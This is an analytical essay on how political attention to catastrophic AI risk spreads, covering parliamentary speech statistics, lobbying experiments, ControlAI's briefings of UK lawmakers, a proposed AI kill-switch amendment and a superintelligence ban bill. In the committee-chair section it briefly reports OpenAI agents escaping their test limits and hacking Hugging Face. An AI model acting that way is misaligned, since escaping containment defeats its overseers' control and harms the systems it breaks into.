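Speeches in the broad first group rose from 1.06% of all substantive speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of those speeches connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches in the group connected to work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all substantive speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%.

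| Share of all substantive speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI or automation, any subject | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Connected to work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Not connected to work | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Work-related speech tripled, while other speech about AI grew by less than a third. Jobs, skills, productivity and similar topics therefore made up about 60% of the increase in parliamentary attention to AI. Read alone, the first row could give the mistaken impression that most of the growth reflected concern about the dangers of frontier models.

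The study doesn't code speeches for catastrophic risk. Speeches on it probably fall mostly in the last row, along with speeches on other AI topics and some that the word lists matched by mistake. A speech that covered both unemployment and loss of control would be in the middle row. The 2026 figures also stop in April, before that year's main arguments about AI safety.

Speech counts also don't show which position speakers took, as was the case for President Trump. The party families differed only modestly in how much they talked about AI and work, but what they said differed greatly. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80–86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were to invest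 in AI or help people adopt it, and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. More speeches about AI may therefore mean more pressure to speed it up.

American speeches on AI and work leaned strongly towards opportunity, but most voters in the exit polls thought that AI would do more harm than good. The speeches concerned AI's effects on work, while the polls asked about its effects on society, and the two measures are several months apart. They don't show whether politicians come to reflect such public attitudes.

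The 1.70% includes speeches by ministers, which is a larger problem for measuring backbench attention. Chueri and Törnberg find that governing parties are more favourable to AI than opposition parties, but this comparison doesn't separate ministers from backbenchers in the governing parties. The rise could come from hundreds of ordinary members each beginning to mention AI, or from a few ministers who now have to announce AI strategies.

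### One member's fifty speeches

Suppose the members of a parliament give fifty speeches on catastrophic AI risk in a year. A speech count is 50 whether one enthusiast gave them all or fifty members gave one each. A concentration measure can separate the two cases. The researcher works out each member's share *s* of the speeches, squares the shares and adds them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (H), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, can also measure how far a few members dominate debate. Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of speakers, meaning the number of equally active members who would produce the same concentration.

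| Invented example | Speeches | Members who spoke | H | Effective number of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member gives all fifty | 50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One gives 26, and 24 others give one each | 50 | 25 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Fifty members give one each | 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 50 |

In the middle row, the busiest member has a share of 0.52 and each of the other 24 has 0.02, so H is 0.52² + 24 × 0.02², or 0.28. Those 24 members give nearly half the speeches, but an H of 0.28 corresponds to fewer than four equally active participants.

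The effective number of speakers can be misleading when a subject is spreading. If the lone enthusiast in the first row gives another fifty speeches the next year and fifty colleagues give one each, the number of speakers rises from 1 to 51. The effective number rises only to 3.9, because the enthusiast still gives half the speeches. Researchers should report both figures. The effective number also can't exceed the number of speeches, so a parliament with five speeches on AI risk will look more concentrated than one with fifty, even if nobody in either speaks twice.

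A subject can have broad support even when speeches on it are highly concentrated. Many parties give each subject to a spokesperson, who makes most of the party's speeches on it. Fifty speeches from an opposition party's technology spokesperson may represent the settled view of two hundred members, and she may become the minister if the party wins the next election. The same number from a member whose own party ignores him would represent much less, but the formula gives an effective number of 1 in both cases, so someone still has to look up who was speaking.

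The same calculation can be applied to parties instead of members. All 107 signatories of the September letter asking Speaker Johnson for a vote on AI safeguards were Democrats, so the effective number of parties was 1. The FRONTIER Act had only eleven co-sponsors in November, but they came from both parties, so its effective number of parties was between about 1.2 (if they split ten to one) and nearly 2 (if they split six to five). Although the letter better shows how far concern had spread among House Democrats, the bill is stronger evidence that some of it might survive a change of majority.

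## What briefing individual lawmakers achieves

A parliament may also start discussing AI risk because a campaign has briefed its members individually. Such a campaign has to get a legislator to answer its first message, meet with it, publicly state support, and then act in parliament. The last step is a law or a change in government policy. Political scientists have run randomised experiments on first messages and on persuasion, but the only evidence on the later steps comes from case histories. One of the fullest covers ControlAI's campaign in Britain.

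### Getting an office to respond

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned each office one of three kinds of email. Some offices got a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics.

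An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well. In an article on the study for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff add that legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, and that offices in states without AI laws were more responsive.

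The two percentages are relative increases, so their practical size depends on the share of the control group that engaged. The article doesn't give that share, so a campaigner can use the results to choose which email to send but not to estimate how many replies to expect. If a third of the offices were in each group, a 34% increase would mean about eight more engaged offices if 1% of the control group engaged, and about 83 more if 10% did.

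A click is also weak evidence of attention. It takes a second, and in most offices an aide probably opened the email, so the legislator may never have heard of the message. Some email security software opens links automatically. Attending a webinar takes an hour and is much better evidence, but the headline figures combine attendance with clicks. They also don't show whether an engaged office did anything about AI the following year.

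### Changing a legislator's position

One experiment suggests that briefing legislators face-to-face can change what they do. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), a staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one-on-one on randomly selected veterans' bills. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor the bills selected for briefings than the others.

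One briefing criticised a drafting flaw in a bill, and legislators who heard the briefing became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is evidence that they were responding to the content. If they had merely been returning a favour for a friendly visit, support should have risen for the flawed bill too.

The briefings had a larger effect when the briefer and the legislator were similar. They also increased polarisation, because they persuaded legislators already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it. For a campaign on AI risk, this would mean that briefings are much better at turning quiet sympathisers into public supporters than at persuading a hostile committee chair.

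Later results were less encouraging. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found an effect of lobbying distinguishable from zero. These results don't rule out a small effect, but they are a reason not to treat the 60% as the normal effect of a meeting.

The difference may come from who was talking to the legislators. The caucus employee worked for them and offered neutral research on veterans' policy, whereas legislators know that a lobbyist wants something. A group that asks politicians to sign a statement about human extinction is closer to the lobbyist. But Zelizer concludes that some legislators avoid taking positions because they lack information, and in 2024 most legislators had very little information about losing control of AI. Neither set of experiments tested a subject this new to legislators.

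### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its British campaign started with no contacts in Parliament and has had about three full-time staff. According to lgonza and a co-author, the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories from several parties by 5 May 2026. Of these signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

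The signatories endorsed a short statement that cites experts who think the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but it does not ask for a ban.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who led most of the meetings, counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026. The parliamentarian was present at 126 of them, and the other 14 were with staff alone. That is unusually direct access. In the United States, lgonza reports, ControlAI met staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but only 18 members of Congress.

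When ControlAI first showed the statement to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. The MPs and staffers had misjudged their colleagues, much as congressional aides misjudged their voters.

About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting the campaign went on to sign. This figure excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before the meeting had properly begun. If all 160 meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, that rate would give about 78 signatures. So roughly 45 of the 125 signatories must have signed without first being briefed, and probably more, since some meetings were follow-ups. The post attributes only five to ten signatures to the roughly 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent to politicians.

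The rate also counts only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more interested than those who never replied. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says that the campaign began with cold approaches to all lawmakers. Westminster has about 1,400 MPs and peers, so the 93 signatories there are about 6.6% of its members, or one in fifteen. (The forum post's figure of 8.9% of all parliamentarians seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories, including those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, by the membership of Westminster alone.) Both figures are fair, but "one in two" is more useful for deciding whether to prepare for a meeting, and "one in fifteen" for estimating how large a coalition to expect.

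Neither figure shows how many people signed because of ControlAI. Unlike Zelizer's experiment, the campaign had no control group, and some of those who signed after a briefing would presumably have signed after an email. Sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development, both mentioned by García Martínez, were also drawing attention to AI. Still, it is hard to believe that a hundred parliamentarians would have signed a statement on extinction within about a year if nobody had asked them.

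**How support spread.** According to García Martínez, the first ten signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters took a risk by going first. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 signatures, and faster after that, as signatories introduced colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

The published totals don't show that this acceleration lasted. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year, or roughly eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". The staff had moved on to drafting legislation, which may explain the slowdown, and some signatories may have lost their seats when Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May count. But the easiest people to persuade may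 also have signed first, as the polarisation in Zelizer's experiment would suggest.

### From signatures to parliamentary action

A signature requires little of a politician after the day of signing. García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do, since going home "very aware" would not help. ControlAI has since brought a list of next steps to its meetings, and its supporters have taken several of those steps.

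**Debates.** Members raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of which was specifically about an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that in the 8 January debate one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. By May, the committee that allots backbenchers' debating time had approved a further debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, which, like the Lords debates, could not bind the government.

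**Written questions** oblige a department to answer, so they take up some of an official's attention, though perhaps very little. On 12 November 2025 a minister replied to a question about superintelligence and national security that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about it but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three weeks later another minister, Kanishka Narayan, opened his answer to a different question with the same sentence. The department had evidently settled on a standard wording, and the second question did not lead it to reconsider.

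In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an AI shutdown amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the amendment's full text. A minister could order a data centre, or an AI system running in it, to shut down if AI had helped to compromise important networks and the result was a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including AI that escapes human oversight.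 But the clause said only that regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so a government that didn't want the power could have accepted the amendment and never written the regulations.

The Commons debated NC12 alongside other proposed changes on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one, on digital sovereignty, by 255 to 77. Ninety MPs would have to change sides to reverse a vote like that. ControlAI's list in May had about half that many MPs, some of them already in opposition parties.

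The bill is close to becoming law. According to UK Parliament, the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December. That timetable lists only the bill's stages, so it does not show whether any part of NC12 remains in the text. Ministers seem unlikely to have accepted the clause in June, because in September they were still only considering such measures.

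Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that it would let the authorities monitor and restrict work leading up to superintelligence, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines the forbidden systems as those that could seriously damage national security because they can displace, get round or disable the human authorities.

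Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers published a letter asking the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Fifteen of them were former ministers, and one, Robin Butler, had been head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer MPs and peers signed the letter than had signed the earlier statement, although the danger had been in the news all summer. Perhaps some supporters of binding rules did not want a ban, or perhaps ControlAI had less time to collect signatures.

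The government declined to back the bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security instead. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but bills that backbenchers introduce this way have only a few Fridays available, and most never get a proper debate. Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law. By the end of November, Burnham was proposing safeguards that did not include a ban.

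After about two years, the campaign had made a lot of progress on the steps that backbenchers control but had stopped at the first one that ministers control. It may have gone further in Canada, where ControlAI had one staff member. Andrea credits the group's work there with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, which, unlike signatures, take up the time of people who control an agenda. ControlAI staff and several well-known researchers gave evidence at the hearings.

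### Comparison with other campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it ranked at or near the top in recruiting parliamentarians, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. Both writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. This conflict of interest matters more here than in their count of ministers' meetings, because here they are judging ControlAI's own work. Their figures for ControlAI come from its reports, its website and conversations with its staff.

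Their closest comparator is Zero Hour, a small group that has asked MPs and peers to back its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. It gained 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. That total covers only Westminster, so the fair comparison is with ControlAI's 93 supporters there. ControlAI's full total of 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year, is about twice Zero Hour's rate but includes lawmakers outside Westminster. The table uses the post's own figures for time and staff, and adds the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership.

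| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |

ControlAI is still faster than Zero Hour, but no more productive for each person working on Parliament. The post measures ControlAI's rate from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians that September. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 56 a year, or 19 for each staff member.

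Zero Hour and the People's Pledge had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, and it had 75,000 registered supporters to write to their MPs. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's subject, by contrast, sounded like science fiction to many of the people it approached. But the comparison probably favours ControlAI in one respect, because it compares ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's average over its whole campaign. Sign-ups probably slow in a campaign's later years, when the lawmakers most willing to sign have already done so.

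Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, works more like ControlAI, with professional staff who deal directly with parliamentarians. It says more than 375 parliamentarians belong to the all-party groups it supports, which are informal cross-party groups on particular subjects. Reaching that number took 40 years, and the charity now has six to eight parliamentary staff. Dividing 375 by 40 is not a meaningful measure of its speed, because keeping politicians informed for decades is a different job from collecting names. Joining an all-party group is a softer commitment than signing ControlAI's statement, according to the post. But membership may also bring a politician back to the subject every few months, whereas signing takes only one decision.

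Lists of supporters also shrink. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's list should shrink less, because it includes members of several parties and about half of its Westminster signatories are peers, who don't face elections.

All these comparisons measure how quickly a campaign gains supporters. Zero Hour's bill has the support of 192 MPs, over four times as many as ControlAI had in May, but it has not become law. A campaign that gains supporters more slowly but has better access to decision-makers could easily be more effective.

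### Whether backbenchers lead to ministers

An obvious objection to ControlAI's campaign is that it has been persuading the wrong people. According to the forum post itself, the campaign has mainly targeted backbench MPs and peers, and has had about one documented ministerial meeting, compared with hundreds for the AI industry. The British government controls most of the Commons' time and can normally win votes there, even against the wishes of a hundred backbenchers who support the campaign.

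A committee chair can do more alone. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI, about OpenAI's agents escaping their test limits and hacking the company Hugging Face. In the letter, reproduced in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements. She gave him two weeks to answer and said she would publish the reply. A backbencher can ask the same question, but the minister has less reason to fear the consequences of a poor answer.

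ControlAI's supporters reply that a coalition is a route to ministers. Ministers are MPs or peers who talk to colleagues in their own party, and a backbencher may become a minister at the next reshuffle. Former ministers still know the people who run departments. A visible list of supporters also lets a cautious minister see that taking the subject seriously won't make her look eccentric, and García Martínez says the campaign's purpose was to create this kind of common knowledge. Andrea similarly describes the order as awareness, then a coalition, then policy.

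The lack of ministers on the list is weak evidence against this reply, because British ministers have to defend government policy in public and could not have signed the September letter even if they agreed with it. If ministers had been persuaded, the evidence would be in what the government does.

The government's actions in autumn 2026 are at least consistent with the reply. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that AI was at a tipping point and could cause significant harm without guardrails. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he would make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency and seek a "Manchester compact" at its summit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI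 Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Eleven weeks earlier, the parliamentarians' letter had asked him to use the G20 to seek an international agreement.

But Burnham's own account of how he came to this view mostly involves other people. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* describes him reading to the committee from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him that weekend. The institute warned, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He said Narayan had raised everyone's understanding far above its level a few months before. He had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and his government was dealing with a cyberattack on the benefits department that he believed AI had enabled. Expert staff, one minister and an emergency seem enough to explain the change without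 a coalition of backbenchers.

But they don't exclude it. Burnham also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. If signatories, or ministers they had spoken to, were among those who persuaded him, the coalition helped create the post from which Narayan then educated the government. Narayan had also spent part of the previous winter signing answers to parliamentary questions about superintelligence. This may have led him to read up on it, or he may just have signed what officials gave him.

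The G20 plan is weak evidence for the same reason. Britain had hosted an AI safety summit in 2023, and a prime minister looking for a theme in 2027 could have thought of AI without a letter. Burnham's agreement to a ban would be better evidence, because few people outside the coalition were asking him for one, but he has not agreed to it.

Several findings would strengthen the case for the coalition. Researchers could check how many signatories have since become ministers, and whether those ministers spent more time on catastrophic risk than colleagues in similar posts. They could request the briefing papers behind the decision to create the cabinet post and see whether officials mentioned pressure from Parliament. A change in the standard answer to written questions would also be some evidence if it came just after a wave of them and before any new accident. So would a concession that ministers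 made because they expected to lose a vote in the Lords, where ControlAI has nearly half of its Westminster supporters and the government cannot rely on a majority.

The narrower security measures that ministers were exploring in September may provide the clearest test. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July a minister told the Lords the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", and described it as a way to seize AI's opportunities. If that bill or a later one included a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and officials' papers showed that they had started from Sobel's amendment, that would be strong evidence that the backbenchers had influenced the government.

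## How public attention reaches decision-makers

Backbenchers are one channel between worried citizens and ministers. Citizens can also vote or contact their own representative, and politicians read some of the same news they do. A leader may also act while the public is indifferent, because he expects voters to blame him later if something goes wrong. Whether a campaign on catastrophic AI risk should spend its money on reaching the public depends largely on how much public concern reaches decision-makers by these routes, and on how the message changes along the way.

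### Elections, letters, news and blame

An issue changes an election only through voters who would switch sides over it. Suppose 2% of a district's voters would decide on AI alone, and three-quarters of them want stricter rules. If one candidate backs stricter rules and the other opposes them, this group gives the first candidate 1.5% of the total vote and the second 0.5%, which adds one point to the first candidate's margin. A one-point change decides very few races, and the effect disappears if both candidates take the same position.

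Contact from constituents can be far more specific than a vote, since a letter can name a bill, but it comes from a minority. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which about 24% of Americans said they had written to a public representative, as well as evidence that politicians give social media messages less weight than other contact.

Barberá and colleagues regard the news media as arguably the main route by which public attention reaches decision-makers. Politicians work to get their priorities covered, and outlets cover what their audiences want to read, so politicians and the public learn about each other from the same news coverage.

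Expected blame is harder to observe. The political scientist V. O. Key described latent public opinion, which voters don't yet hold but an accident or a hostile advertisement could produce. R. Douglas Arnold later argued that members of Congress consider how inattentive voters would react if a challenger told them about a vote. A minister warned in writing about loss of control may reason the same way, because an inquiry after an accident would find the warning.

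Fear of blame is a weak incentive to prevent rare disasters. If the chance of a major AI accident were 1% a year, a leader who expected to serve four years would have about a 4% chance of facing one in office, while strict rules would hurt the leader politically at once. Voters don't seem to correct for this by rewarding prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although a dollar of preparation saved an estimated fifteen dollars of later damage. Fear of blame probably pushes leaders towards preventing accidents that people would survive, such as a large cyberattack, rather than human extinction, which would leave no voters to blame them.

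### Who leads and who follows

Politicians and the public tend to care about the same issues at the same time, but that doesn't show which group paid attention first. Monthly polls are too infrequent to tell, so Barberá and colleagues used Twitter, where both post daily. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of the Congress that sat in 2013 and 2014, and every tweet from four samples of American users. One sample was about 25,000 users picked at random. Another was 10,000 users who followed at least one of five large news outlets, whom the researchers treated as the attentive public. The other two were 10,000 supporters of each party, defined as users who followed three or more of its members of Congress and none of the other party's. The researchers also tracked 36 large news outlets.

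A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the tweets into 100 topics. After dropping the non-political ones and merging duplicates, the researchers had 46 issues, including gun violence, the minimum wage and surveillance by the National Security Agency. None was AI. They then estimated how each group's attention to an issue on one day depended on every group's attention over the previous seven:

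Zᵢ(t) = α + Σₖ Σₚ βₖ,ₚ Zₖ(t − p) + error, for p = 1 to 7

Here Zᵢ(t) is the share of group i's attention that goes to the issue on day t, in log odds because most shares are close to zero. α is the usual level for that issue, and each β is the weight of group k's attention p days earlier. If the public's past attention helps predict Congress's attention today, even after allowing for Congress's own past attention, the public leads in a statistical sense.

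The table gives the model's prediction for Congress when a group that had been ignoring an issue starts giving it 10% of its attention. The responses are in percentage points, added up over 15 days.

| Group whose attention rises | Democrats, one-day rise | Democrats, lasting rise | Republicans, one-day rise | Republicans, lasting rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | 3 | 7 | about 3 | similar to Democrats |
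| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| General public | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The effects in the other direction were smaller. When Republicans in Congress increased their attention to an issue by ten points for a day, their supporters increased theirs by about 1.25 points, less than half the response of Republicans in Congress when supporters' attention rose first. But members of Congress talk about politics more than even their supporters do, so large shifts in attention are more likely to start in Congress.

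Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators mainly follow their own party's supporters, follow attentive citizens somewhat less, and rarely follow the general public. Their estimates suggest that the general public has slightly more influence than this. Among Democrats in Congress, an increase in attention to an issue by randomly chosen Twitter users produced two-thirds of the response that the same increase by party supporters did. A bigger limit on the general public's influence is that it hardly ever gives a tenth of its attention to one political issue. Its attention had some of its strongest effects on Democrats over student debt and on Republicans over the use of force in Syria. Congress also followed the general public slightly more in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

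News coverage predicted what Congress would talk about better than congressional discussion predicted news coverage. Coverage also followed the concerns of party supporters more than those of other people, so a worry that spreads among partisans can reach Congress through the press as well as directly.

These jumps in attention were not randomly assigned, so an event that reached activists on Monday and Congress on Tuesday would look like activists influencing Congress. Leaders who act to avoid future blame create the opposite error, because they move before the public and so appear to lead it. A tweet also takes a politician no more effort than a sentence in a speech, and it may have no effect on what Congress passes.

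Two of the same researchers, Andreu Casas and Jonathan Nagler, later worked on a study of state legislatures that used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, their research centre at New York University, reports that state lawmakers followed the concerns of people in their own state, above all partisans who watched state politics closely. Lawmakers also followed members of Congress and, to a lesser degree, local news outlets. National outlets and the presidents of the time, Trump and Biden, had no substantial effect.

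Congress takes up most of a president's priorities, but a campaigner who wins over the president shouldn't expect state legislatures to follow. This matters for AI because states have passed most of America's AI laws.

### When the issue is AI

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, applied similar methods to AI. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from January 2017 to December 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to classify each text as being about innovation (AI's effects on growth and industry), ethics (such as bias, rights, transparency and safety) or competition, mainly with China. A text could fall into more than one category, or none.

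Schiff then compared the groups week by week using two models. The first, a regression, tested whether two groups' attention rose in the same week, allowing for trends in each series. The second was like the model for Congress above, but included all three groups and delays of up to two weeks. The table gives the regression's estimate of how much Congress's attention changed when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, as it might in a busy but not extraordinary week.

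| Subject of the public's tweets | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Change from usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Congress had much less effect on the public than the public had on Congress, raising the public's tweeting by 2.4%. The pattern was the same in the other model, where the public accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

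Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only when it talked about AI in general or about its economic side. The data support the lack of influence on competition with China, but the result for ethics is less clear. Congress sent only 413 tweets on AI ethics in three years, fewer than three a week, and with so few tweets a real effect of 13% could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The effects that were significant are also small in absolute terms. Congress, a body of 535 people, sent one and a half extra tweets a week in response to several million messages.

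In Schiff's study, "the public" means people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom were probably developers, investors or marketers. They may have been more like the attentive public in Barberá and colleagues' earlier study than like its random sample. That would help explain why Schiff found public influence on Congress where the earlier study found very little, and perhaps why economic talk had the most influence.

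Congress also took up ethics largely without prompting from this public. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Someone else must have brought the subject to Congress, perhaps academics, campaign groups or newspapers. A warning about catastrophic risk could presumably reach Congress the same way.

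The study can't show whether it now does, because its data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT and long before the alarm of September 2026. Safety was also only one of many subjects in the ethics category, so the results don't isolate fear of catastrophe even for 2019.

### Business when few people are watching

If the general public seldom sets the agenda, other groups have more room to do so. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business does best on issues few voters follow. His main example was hostile takeover law in several European countries and Japan. The subject interested few people other than company managers, and managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Executive pay, however, angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to defy the same managers.

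When few voters follow an issue, a legislator gains little from mastering the details and so tends to rely on people who already know them, usually industry employees. Journalists do much the same. Once voters care, a politician can win support by taking on the industry, and its technical knowledge protects it less.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They expect the technology lobby and a sympathetic Trump administration to produce policy that favours speed over safety unless there is a large public mobilisation. The British meeting lists, on which companies took most of the places, are consistent with this, as is a US Senate vote in July 2025. Much of the AI industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and the proposal had advanced far in a budget bill before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 after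 a public row.

American limits on selling advanced chips to China are harder to reconcile with Culpepper's argument. The government imposed them in October 2022 with almost no public attention and at great cost to Nvidia. Security officials had their own reasons for acting and enough expertise not to depend on the company's advice. But in 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied President Trump, the administration allowed some restricted sales again.

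AI companies also disagree with one another. California's SB 53 passed with little public interest, and Anthropic supported it. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht rejects the comparison of AI regulation's supporters to small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because these supporters have their own money, policy experts and access. The industry's advantage on issues that get little public attention seems to depend on how much officials rely on it to explain its own models. An institute that can test those models itself reduces that reliance, whether or not voters are paying attention.

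Public anger also weakens companies mainly on the issue that provoked it. In September, the House committee that approved bills on data centres' electricity costs had still not held a hearing on the FRONTIER Act. A company could lose every dispute over its power supply and still be free to train whatever models it chooses.

### The Big Ask

In climate policy, mass pressure did lead to a law. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched a British campaign called the Big Ask, with the singer Thom Yorke as its best-known supporter. Its only demand was a law obliging the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, roughly 300 for each constituency, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed a motion supporting the idea. (The 10,000 emails from ControlAI's subscribers come to about 15 for each constituency.) The Climate Change Act became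 law in November 2008, and only a handful of MPs voted against it.

Nearly two-thirds of MPs supported the motion, but it had no legal force, so it can't explain the Act by itself. Several people with control over the agenda came to want a law at about the same time. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to change his party's image. He called for a climate bill, and the Labour government risked looking less green than its opponents. David Miliband, who became environment secretary in 2006, was keen to act. That October, the economist Nicholas Stern concluded in a review for the government that strong early action would cost much less than climate change itself. Ministers announced a bill the following month.

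Public pressure helped to get a law onto the agenda, but a few specialists decided how it would work. Friends of the Earth had published its own draft bill, and Bryony Worthington, who had worked on the campaign, joined the government team that wrote the official one. The campaign had asked for cuts of 3% a year, but the Act set limits for five-year periods, partly because a cold winter can push up emissions in a single year.

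It is hard to say how much the letters contributed. Cameron might have taken up the environment without them, and rivalry between the parties might have produced some sort of bill. But 300 letters in a constituency make it easier for a party leader to believe that the subject will win votes, and for a nervous MP to sign a motion. My best guess is that without the letters, the law would have been weaker and passed later.

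AI campaigners could copy parts of this, particularly the single demand and the ready draft. Other parts would be harder to copy, because climate policy already had a department, decades of measurements and a quantity that a law could limit, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. The Act also spread its costs across the whole economy and over many years, whereas the costs of a ban on superintelligence would fall immediately on a few companies with very good access to ministers.

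### A narrow circle or a mass movement

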